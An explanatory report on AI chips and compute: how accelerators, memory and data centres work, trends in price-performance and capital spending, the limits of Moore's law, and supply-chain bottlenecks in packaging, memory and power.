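# AI hardware, the pace of AI progress, and whether working on hardware reduces AI risk

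## What AI hardware is and what it does in AI development

AI hardware is the computing equipment that companies and researchers use to build and run artificial intelligence. Its main components are AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI models. It also includes the memory, cables, servers and buildings that the chips need to work. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium series. A leading chip costs about as much as a new car, and the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so the quality and number of chips affect how fast AI improves. People who fear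 harm from AI disagree about whether better hardware is bad.

### What an AI chip does

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how these work in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that represents its strength. To compute a unit's output, the machine multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection and adds up the results.

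A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs about two million operations, because each output takes 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions. Large models have many layers, each far wider than this. The work is repetitive, and no output in a layer depends on any other in that layer, so a machine with enough arithmetic circuits can calculate all 1,000 outputs at the same time.

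A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every laptop, suits this work badly. For each calculation, it fetches values from memory and writes the result back, and memory is slow compared with arithmetic. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a guide for customers, describes this as a trade-off for flexibility, since a CPU can do tasks as different as running a word processor and controlling a rocket engine. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work at once. A TPU gives up most of the remaining flexibility. Its multipliers are arranged in a grid, each connected directly to its neighbours. The chip loads the weights into the grid, data flows through, and each multiplier passes its result straight to the next without accessing memory.

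The first TPU, for example, got its speed from a grid of 65,536 multipliers (256 rows of 256), as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) reported in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Each multiplier did one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, 700 million times a second, so the grid could do about 92 trillion operations per second (65,536 × 2 × 700 million). The Intel server CPU in the same data centres could do at most 2.6 trillion. Control circuits covered only 2% of the TPU, a much smaller share than in a CPU.

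AI chips also gain speed by calculating less precisely. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so developers have cut the length of the numbers from 32 bits (binary digits) to 8 or even 4, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the total advantage over CPUs at tens to thousands of times, and equated a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of improvement in CPUs. A company could in principle train a leading model on CPUs, but it would be too expensive and slow to be practical.

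### Memory, links and data centres

An AI chip's speed depends on how quickly its memory supplies data, as well as how quickly it does arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to its published specifications. The advertised figure is twice as high, but it assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the chip can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. An 8-bit weight fills one byte, and each use of it takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. To keep all its arithmetic circuits busy, the chip therefore has to apply each weight to nearly 300 separate pieces of input before it fetches the next one.

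Operators deal with this by processing many inputs in a batch, and designers by placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. Even so, memory is often the limit. Jouppi and colleagues measured six Google applications on the first TPU, which did not have HBM, and found that the speed of its memory limited four of them.

Memory capacity is also a constraint. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 chips, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Nvidia's link between GPUs carries 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as the standard connection inside a server.

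Dense packing keeps the links short but creates a heat problem. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 of the newer Blackwell GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data centre for other purposes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The building's main functions are to supply electricity and remove heat. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves the AI developer OpenAI, will need about as much power as Seattle and cost about $32 billion to build and equip.

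### How to count compute

Engineers measure the size of a computing job in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Engineers measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

The largest known training run as of mid-2026 produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would take around 400,000 years to do that much computation. A single H100, at its peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, would take 16,000 years. A hundred thousand H100s, roughly the computing power xAI used, would take two months at peak speed, though no real cluster runs at peak speed the whole time.

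A new AI chip can do as much computation as several older ones, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which happens to be close to the number of chips sold.

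The unit is based on chips' rated arithmetic performance and ignores memory and the links between chips, an omission that can matter a lot. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agent figure comes from a newer index that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

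### Training, inference and experiments

Training sets a model's weights. The model works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues write that the first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Shorter rounds of training then fit the model to particular tasks. Inference is using the trained model. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, for example, chips process the request using weights that no longer change. Experiments are research runs that don't become products. Developers use them to test designs at a smaller scale, generate artificial training data and prepare for the full-scale training run.

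The final training run uses a small part of an AI developer's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of its released models. Inference, which is running models to serve users, cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. By 2025, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between inference and all research and training combined, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

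An extra chip does not automatically speed up AI research, because it may be used only to answer customers' questions. But serving users and improving AI are now less clearly separate. Reasoning systems, which are models that work through intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems when they use more compute at inference. More or faster chips can therefore improve what an existing model achieves without new training.

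### Who makes the chips and who uses them

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design AI chips. Nvidia accounts for about half of all units sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Most designers send their blueprints to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips and joins them to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. US export controls have restricted Huawei from using TSMC, and it relies on a separate supply chain.

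Large technology companies buy most of the finished hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and most of them rent part of it out as cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from these companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that these four developers and xAI, the five with the most compute, probably used less than half of the world's total at that point. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

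### From graphics cards to AI chips

GPUs began as chips for computer graphics. Drawing a picture means repeating the same small calculation for many pixels, and neural networks also repeat simple calculations many times. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network, now known as AlexNet, on two gaming GPUs with three gigabytes of memory each. Training took five to six days and used 1.2 million labelled pictures. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The researchers wrote that the network's size was limited by the memory of their GPUs and by how long they were willing to wait for training, and they expected results to improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. The contest's best error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% within a few years.

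Google discussed special chips for its data centres as early as 2006 but saw no need for them, because the few programs that could use them ran on spare capacity at almost no cost. That changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition by neural network would force it to double its data centres. Engineers designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months. Jouppi and colleagues found it 15 to 30 times faster at inference than the CPU and GPU of its day, but Google kept buying GPUs for training. Later TPUs also handle training, and Nvidia has added units for matrix arithmetic to its GPUs, so the two designs have become more similar.

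### Compute among the inputs to progress

Bengio and colleagues describe three inputs to progress in frontier AI: compute, algorithms and data. With more compute, developers can train larger models on larger datasets. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, beat its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although it probably took less compute to train. Data is the text, images and artificial examples that models learn from, and both its quality and its amount matter. Hardware directly supplies only compute, but it also contributes to algorithms and data, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms and generate artificial data.

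In the debate about hardware, "AI risk" refers mainly to three dangers. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The second is misuse, such as for cyberattacks or developing biological weapons. The third is concentration of power, in which AI lets a small group dominate everyone else.

This raises two questions for current and potential chip designers. How much does hardware determine the pace of AI progress, given that algorithms and data also matter? And should someone worried about AI risk work on hardware at all, whether to make chips faster, control who gets them, or build in checks on their use?

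## How chips and spending multiply computing power

How much computing power the world adds in a year depends on how much money companies spend on AI chips and how much speed each dollar buys. The speed per dollar is known as price-performance, and the relation is a simple multiplication:

new compute per year = spending on AI chips × price-performance

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion in one year on chips that cost $25,000 each, which gets them four million chips. The next year they spend $170 billion on a new chip that costs $50,000 but runs three times as fast. They get 3.4 million chips with as much computing power as 10.2 million of the old ones, or 2.55 times as much as they bought the year before. Spending contributed a factor of 1.7 and price-performance a factor of 1.5, because buyers got three times the speed for twice the price.

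The equation separates what chip engineers contribute to the growth of compute from what investors contribute. It is true by definition, so it cannot explain why spending or price-performance rises.

### Where the gains in each chip come from

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released up to 2025. For the fastest GPU of each year since 2007, peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose about 69% a year and the launch price about 23% a year. Speed per dollar therefore rose roughly 37% a year (1.69 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.37).

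Transistors, the electrical switches that make up a chip's circuits, have become smaller, so more arithmetic circuits fit on the same area of silicon. Smaller transistors also used to switch faster, but that benefit has ended. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to Constantin's 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff*. Shrinking transistors now helps mainly by letting more circuits work at the same time.

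Chips have also grown. Nvidia's dies, the single pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, grew until they approached the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. With its Blackwell generation, released in 2024, Nvidia began joining two dies with a very fast connection so that they work as one GPU. It had put two dies on one board years earlier, but the link between them was slow. Joining dies raises a chip's speed much more than its speed per dollar, because the buyer also pays for twice the silicon.

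Matrix units brought a bigger jump. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third grid to the result. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, which a Tensor Core does in one tick. Later versions handle larger grids. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Tensor Cores, together with the circuits for 16-bit numbers Nvidia had introduced a year earlier, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

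Using shorter numbers made chips even faster, and Nvidia's chips gained support for 6-bit and 4-bit formats in 2024. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from shortening numbers were used up by 2025, since a 4-bit number leaves little to cut. Nvidia has also taken resources away from long numbers, and the 64-bit speed of its best chips, which matters for scientific simulation, peaked in 2022 and then fell.

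Memory and the links between chips determine how much of a chip's peak speed a model can use, though they don't raise the peak itself. Nvidia's move to high-bandwidth memory in 2016 helped the memory capacity and bandwidth (the amount of data memory can deliver per second) of its top chips each grow by about 30% a year. When a model is too large for one chip's memory, faster links between chips let it use more of their speed.

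"Huang's law", a well-known summary of this progress, exaggerates it. The law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compares the 16-bit speed of older chips with the 4-bit speed of newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues write that this comparison gives a rate of progress nearly double their own estimate, and that the number of bits cannot keep falling.

### When the chip waits for its memory

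Chip speed has grown by 69% a year and memory bandwidth by 30%, so the number of operations a top chip can do while fetching one byte has grown by about 30% a year. Engineers call the limit that memory bandwidth places on performance the memory wall.

When a language model with 70 billion one-byte weights runs on a single Nvidia H100 for a single user, it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights for each token. At 3.35 trillion bytes a second, that takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, two operations per weight, takes about 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with twice the peak arithmetic speed and the same memory would not write the answer any faster.

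Batching requests lets many users share each reading of the weights. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 7 milliseconds, less than the 21 needed to read the weights, so the chip produces 100 tokens in the time it needed for one. But each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip must read along with the weights for every new token, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain in a post for the cloud company DigitalOcean. In this example the weights leave only 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes free for these stores, which limits how many people the chip can serve at once.

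Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 comes close to isolating the effect of memory. The chips use the same die design and have the same arithmetic capacity, but the H200 has more and faster memory. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much output as the H100 on a 70-billion-weight model. The two chips would look equal if compared only by peak operations.

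Training suffers less from this problem, because it processes many examples together. Even so, Constantin estimated in 2023 that training runs used 30 to 75% of their chips' peak speed at best. All the growth rates below refer to peak speed, so they can overstate progress, but they can also understate it when designers improve memory and links faster than arithmetic. For example, Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than peak compute over the past year.

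### How fast price-performance has risen

In 2026, Epoch AI estimated the price-performance of the AI chips that companies bought. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it multiplied the number of units sold of each of 24 chip models by that chip's peak performance. It then added up the results and divided the total by the money spent on those chips, in constant 2025 dollars. The estimate therefore gives more weight to chips that sold in larger numbers.

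Price-performance rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Until mid-2024, while the H100 dominated sales, it rose by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The average dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more performance than the average dollar spent in 2024. Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation are weak evidence for a trend, and data ending in mid-2024 would have shown almost no growth.

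Estimates of hardware progress also depend on how performance is measured. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so halving the bits raises the score only if it more than doubles the speed. It does in Nvidia's B300, the GPU inside the GB300 system, which is about three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. On this measure, a GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. The gain is smaller for developers who cannot use 4-bit numbers. In its sales data, Epoch AI counts a B300 as about 2.5 H100s and prices it at $43,000, against $26,000 for an H100 in 2025, which works out to about 1.5 times the 8-bit speed per dollar.

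The pace was slower over a longer period. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips puts the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years, or 32% a year, a little below the 37% that follows from the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues. Comparing two individual chips gives a higher rate. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 at about 5.5 times the price, after inflation, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is again about 49% a year. But the P100 came out a year before Nvidia introduced matrix units, so the comparison includes a one-time jump.

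In these data, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers more than four times. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI measures the cost of the chips differently. Nvidia sells its chips to outside customers, so Epoch AI uses the sale price, which includes Nvidia's high profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay manufacturing partners to produce them. Google does save money by using its own chips, but an outside buyer would probably pay more than the production cost for a TPU, and a customer who rents one also pays Google's margin.

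### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Capital spending, or capex, is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that the combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown by about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. If chip spending grows at the same rate, new compute should multiply by about 2.5 each year (1.7 × 1.49).

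Because the two factors multiply, we can divide the growth fairly between them by comparing their logarithms, which add. The natural logarithm is 0.53 for spending (a factor of 1.7) and 0.40 for chips (a factor of 1.49). Better chips therefore account for 0.40 of the total 0.93, or 43% of the growth, and spending accounts for the other 57%.

The product is consistent with a direct count of the computing capacity sold. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales of capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the success of ChatGPT, they grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the data do not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

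The close agreement is partly luck, because capex covers much more than chips. Chip spending on its own gives a similar figure for recent years, though. In Epoch AI's price-performance data, it rose from $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 1.75-fold a year. Adding up the quarters also shows how much the split between money and better chips can change from one year to the next:

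| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip spending (2025 dollars) | $39 billion to $120 billion (3.1×) | $120 billion to $196 billion (1.6×) |
| Price-performance | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| New compute | 3.8× | 3.1× |
| Share of growth from better chips (logarithms) | 15% | 57% |

In 2024, compute grew mainly because companies bought many more chips of a design that was already two years old. In 2025, the new generation of chips contributed more than the increase in spending. In H100-equivalents, which leave out the newest chips' extra 4-bit speed, new compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and better chips accounted for about half of the growth. Averaged over several years, 40% is a reasonable estimate of the share from better chips, but individual years can differ widely from it.

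*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) splits growth differently, into the number of chips and the performance per chip. Each grew 1.6-fold a year, so the performance of the leading AI supercomputers also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Part of the gain in performance per chip also comes from higher spending, because newer chips cost more.

### What the technology companies are spending in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan $720 to 740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' announcements. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Google $195 to 205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to 145 billion. In the third quarter alone the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the annual total at nearly three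 times the level of two years ago, which is again about 1.7-fold growth a year.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that capital spending by five technology giants could reach a combined $828 billion. Epoch AI had calculated that the five companies in its own series would spend $770 billion if the trend continued, but noted that company statements and analysts' projections suggested a lower total. The comparison is loose because companies define capital spending differently, but spending does not seem to have slowed the way those projections implied.

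Only part of this money buys AI chips. In 2025, the five companies in Epoch AI's series spent nearly $500 billion, while all the AI chips that Epoch AI priced that year cost $196 billion. Even if those companies had bought them all, chips would have made up about two-fifths of their capital spending. The rest goes to things like servers, buildings and power equipment, and some of it has nothing to do with AI.

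More spending also does not automatically buy more compute. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. When memory, advanced packaging or electricity is in short supply, some of the extra spending may raise prices instead of adding compute.

### Whether Moore's law is ending

Moore's law, named after Intel's Gordon Moore, holds that the number of transistors that fit on a chip for the same price doubles about every two years. If this trend ends, an important source of cheaper computing will disappear.

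Constantin argues that the part about price has already failed, because the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. Manufacturers can still fit more transistors on a chip, but two physical limits could end that too. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and at some size the random motion of heat is enough to switch them by accident. Constantin expected silicon chips to reach this point by about 2030. The second limit comes from the ultraviolet light used to print circuits, which cannot draw details much smaller than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, the head of the chip industry's planning organisation, expected chips to reach that limit around 2029.

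The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips, however, doubled every 1.3 years, according to measurements by Del Sozzo and colleagues. That is nearly as fast as Intel's desktop processors sped up in the late 1990s, when Moore's law was at its strongest. Unlike those earlier gains, Nvidia's came with higher power use and a steep rise in price. Its top chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

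These two accounts are compatible, because designers have found ways to get more AI arithmetic out of each transistor. The disagreement is about how long they can keep doing this. Matrix units are already standard in AI chips, and number formats have little room left to shrink. Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves say specialisation allows progress "at least temporarily".

Constantin lists possible replacements. Stacking layers of circuits could increase transistor density at least tenfold by 2030, and more specialised designs could increase speed by up to another factor of ten. Devices that compute with light, or with other kinds of switches, might bring a fivefold to thousandfold gain, or may never become commercial products. Stacking looks the most credible, since memory makers have sold stacked chips for years, but stacks trap heat.

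Forecasts that growth in computing power will stop abruptly deserve some caution. Constantin also sketched a scenario in which slow memory would limit the growth of training compute to a factor of three by 2030. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year, which triples it in about 14 months. Companies achieved this largely by connecting far more chips, each with its own memory. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and by 2024 xAI had one with 200,000. Constantin correctly predicted that continued growth would require many more chips and much more money.

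Prices could also fall without any engineering progress. At the end of 2025, each dollar Google spent on its TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much performance as the average dollar spent on AI chips. If competition forced Nvidia to accept smaller margins, buyers could gain some of that difference, though only once. Over the next few years, growth in price-performance seems more likely to slow towards its long-run rate, or somewhat below it, than to stop.

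### Growth without better chips

If chips stopped improving and spending kept growing 1.7-fold a year, new compute would double about every 16 months instead of every nine. Over five years the difference is large:

| Spending growth per year | Price-performance growth per year | New compute per year after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 1.49× (2023–2025 rate) | about 100× |
| 1.7× | 1.32× (long-run rate) | about 57× |
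| 1.7× | none | about 14× |
| none | 1.49× | about 7× |

This calculation treats spending and price-performance as independent, and they probably aren't. If chips stopped getting better, each new AI system would cost more to train and run than companies now expect, and investors might cut back. On the other hand, buying chips would become more attractive. Epoch AI found that developers published their last frontier model trained on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, because newer chips did the work more cheaply. Without better chips to replace it, a chip would keep its value until it wore out. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

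Making up for lost chip progress by spending more would also take much more electricity. According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency and price-performance of AI chips have improved at about the same rate, so the power they draw per dollar of their price has stayed roughly constant. If chips stopped improving, companies would have to increase both their spending and their power supply 2.5-fold every year to keep compute growing at that rate.

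Spending cannot keep growing even 1.7-fold a year for long. That rate would raise the annual capital spending of five companies from $828 billion in 2026 to about $4 trillion in 2029, and investors are already worried about the effect on cash flow. If spending levelled off, only better chips would increase the amount of compute added each year. The total stock would still grow, because most old chips keep running. It roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so companies added around 13 million that year. Adding the same number each year, with no increase in spending and no better chips, would increase the stock by two-thirds in the first year and by 40% in the second.

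## The supply chain and the links that limit it

Spending on AI chips adds computing power only if suppliers can deliver the chips and data centres can house and power them. One to three companies do nearly all the work at several steps between a chip's design and its use in a data centre, and capacity at most steps takes years to expand.

### From a design to a finished chip

A chip designer such as Nvidia first describes the circuits in code. Design software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and simulates it, so engineers can find mistakes before manufacture. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of this software. Copying the software costs almost nothing, so this step depends on engineers' time, not factory capacity.

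A factory, or fab, then builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and *DRAM Shortage Will Constrain AI Infrastructure Buildout Through 2027* (2026) gives this as one reason why memory production is hard to expand.

TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. It makes the logic dies, the parts of an AI chip that do the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment.

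The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different factories, where SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack dies of DRAM, the working memory in laptops and phones. These three companies control 95% of the world's memory supply, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and SK Hynix is Nvidia's main supplier. HBM needs far more wafers than ordinary DRAM for the same capacity, because its dies are larger and manufacturers must also stack and test them. An executive of the research firm TechInsights gave this explanation at a seminar covered in *AI가 바꾼 공식* (박, 2026), a Korean news report. Each extra stack of HBM therefore leaves less manufacturing capacity for ordinary memory.

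Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the memory. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Intel sells an alternative called EMIB but has never made it at the volume Google or Amazon would need, according to the website Live in the Future.

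### From a chip to a working data centre

Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble most AI servers. They combine AI chips with CPUs, network equipment and power supplies, and a shortage of any of these can delay a server. Intel's finance chief has estimated unmet demand for CPUs at billions of dollars, and server CPU prices rose 10 to 20% within a couple of months, according to the podcast SuperDataScience.

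Far more companies build data centres than make chips, but many of these builders have little experience. First-time developers account for almost half of the planned US capacity, according to BloombergNEF figures cited in the newspaper column *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026). Data centres get electricity from the local grid or from on-site generators, often gas turbines, which are also in short supply.

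### How long new capacity takes

As AI developers plan larger expansions, they wait longer between deciding to expand and getting the compute. A developer that spends less than $30 million can rent GPUs almost at once, and one that spends up to $1 billion can buy them in about half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Larger expansions require new data centres, power plants and fabs, which take longer to build.

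Memory makers also have a financial reason to expand slowly. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, an analysis from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that their industry has a history of booms and busts, and that they fear too much investment could cause another collapse when demand cools.

| Step | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|
| Logic fab | about 2 years for a major upgrade (Epoch AI) |
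| Memory fab | at least 2 years (CIGI) or more than 3 (TechInsights, in 박) |
| Advanced packaging line | 12–18 months in ideal conditions (Live in the Future) |
| Installing delivered servers | weeks to 3 months (Epoch AI, from statements by the cloud company CoreWeave) |
| Data centre | 1–2 years, or 2–3 for the largest (Epoch AI) |
| Grid connection | 18–36 months, plus 18–24 for transformers (SuperDataScience) |

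TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an October 2026 earnings call that the company was expanding faster than ever, with nearly 25 construction projects under way. TSMC also announced an extra fab in Taiwan for its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. It expects volume production there in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report of the call. TSMC's second fab in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. For memory, Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won (about $600 billion) on four new fabs in South Korea. None of these plants can relieve a shortage in 2026, when supply depends mostly on what companies decided to build in 2023 and 2024.

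### The bottleneck rule

An AI chip can do useful work only if it has a logic die, memory and electricity, and more of one cannot replace another. If we measure each input by the number of chips it can support, total output equals the smallest of them:

working chips = min(logic dies, memory, power)

Suppose that in a year TSMC can make logic dies for 10 million chips, memory makers can supply enough memory for 7 million, and data centres have power for 8 million. Companies can then run 7 million chips. If TSMC doubles its output to 20 million dies, the total stays at 7 million and 13 million dies go unused. But if memory makers supply enough for one more chip, companies can run one more, until they reach 8 million and power becomes the bottleneck.

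The supply chain is more flexible than the rule implies. Designers can change how much of each input a chip needs. If they cut the memory in each chip by an eighth, the memory for 7 million chips would be enough for 8 million, though each chip would serve fewer users or run large models more slowly. When power is short, operators can unplug old chips and use the electricity for new ones that do more computation per watt.

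AI companies can also take inputs from other industries. In 2025 they could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but they already used nearly all the HBM and CoWoS capacity and had to wait for suppliers to expand it. The inputs also affect each other. A teaching model from a Stanford course treats chips, energy and memory as separate limits, although according to its notes, more chips also increase the demand for energy. The rule is therefore most accurate over a year or two, before companies can redesign chips or build new plants.

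### Packaging was the first bottleneck, then memory

Packaging held back AI chip production for about two years, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, an industry newsletter. At the end of 2023, TSMC could process only 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four big US designers used nearly all of this capacity. TSMC raised it to 65,000 to 75,000 a month by the end of 2025, and the research firm TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, about nine times the level three years earlier.

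Memory became the link that most limited supply during 2025. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the H200, and Google's newest TPUs also use more HBM than their predecessors. In the second half of the year, the four designers bought nearly all the HBM in the world. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the ASML machines to equip them.

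SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The company has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity under long-term agreements. As a seller, SK Hynix benefits when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts, so its forecast deserves some caution. But Intel's chief executive, whose company buys memory, also saw no relief before 2028.

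Supply remained tight at other links in 2026. In June, Wei said that demand had exceeded what TSMC could supply and added, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September, TSMC's two most advanced processes and CoWoS were in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Logic may limit supply more than it did in 2025, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre process and AI will take a larger share of that process's capacity.

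These reports do not necessarily contradict TrendForce's estimate that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would shrink from 20% to 10% during 2026, since a 10% gap is still a shortage. Several inputs can also be short at once because companies have different contracts and stocks. One designer may have memory but lack packaging, while another has the opposite problem.

### What prices show about the shortages

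Profit margins help show which inputs are scarce, because the supplier of a scarce input can charge far more than it costs to make. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion, a margin of about 80%. TSMC has fewer competitors but expected a lower operating margin, 56.5 to 58.5%, for the following quarter. This fits with memory being the scarcer input, although SK Hynix's profit comes from all its memory, not only HBM.

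Memory also makes up a growing share of AI chip component costs. Its share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Part of the increase is due to chips having more memory, so it does not reflect scarcity alone.

The shortage has spread to other products. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will use 50 to 70% of all memory chips produced in 2026. Dell expected to raise computer prices by 15 to 20%. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reports that graphics card prices were still rising in November as DRAM supply tightened.

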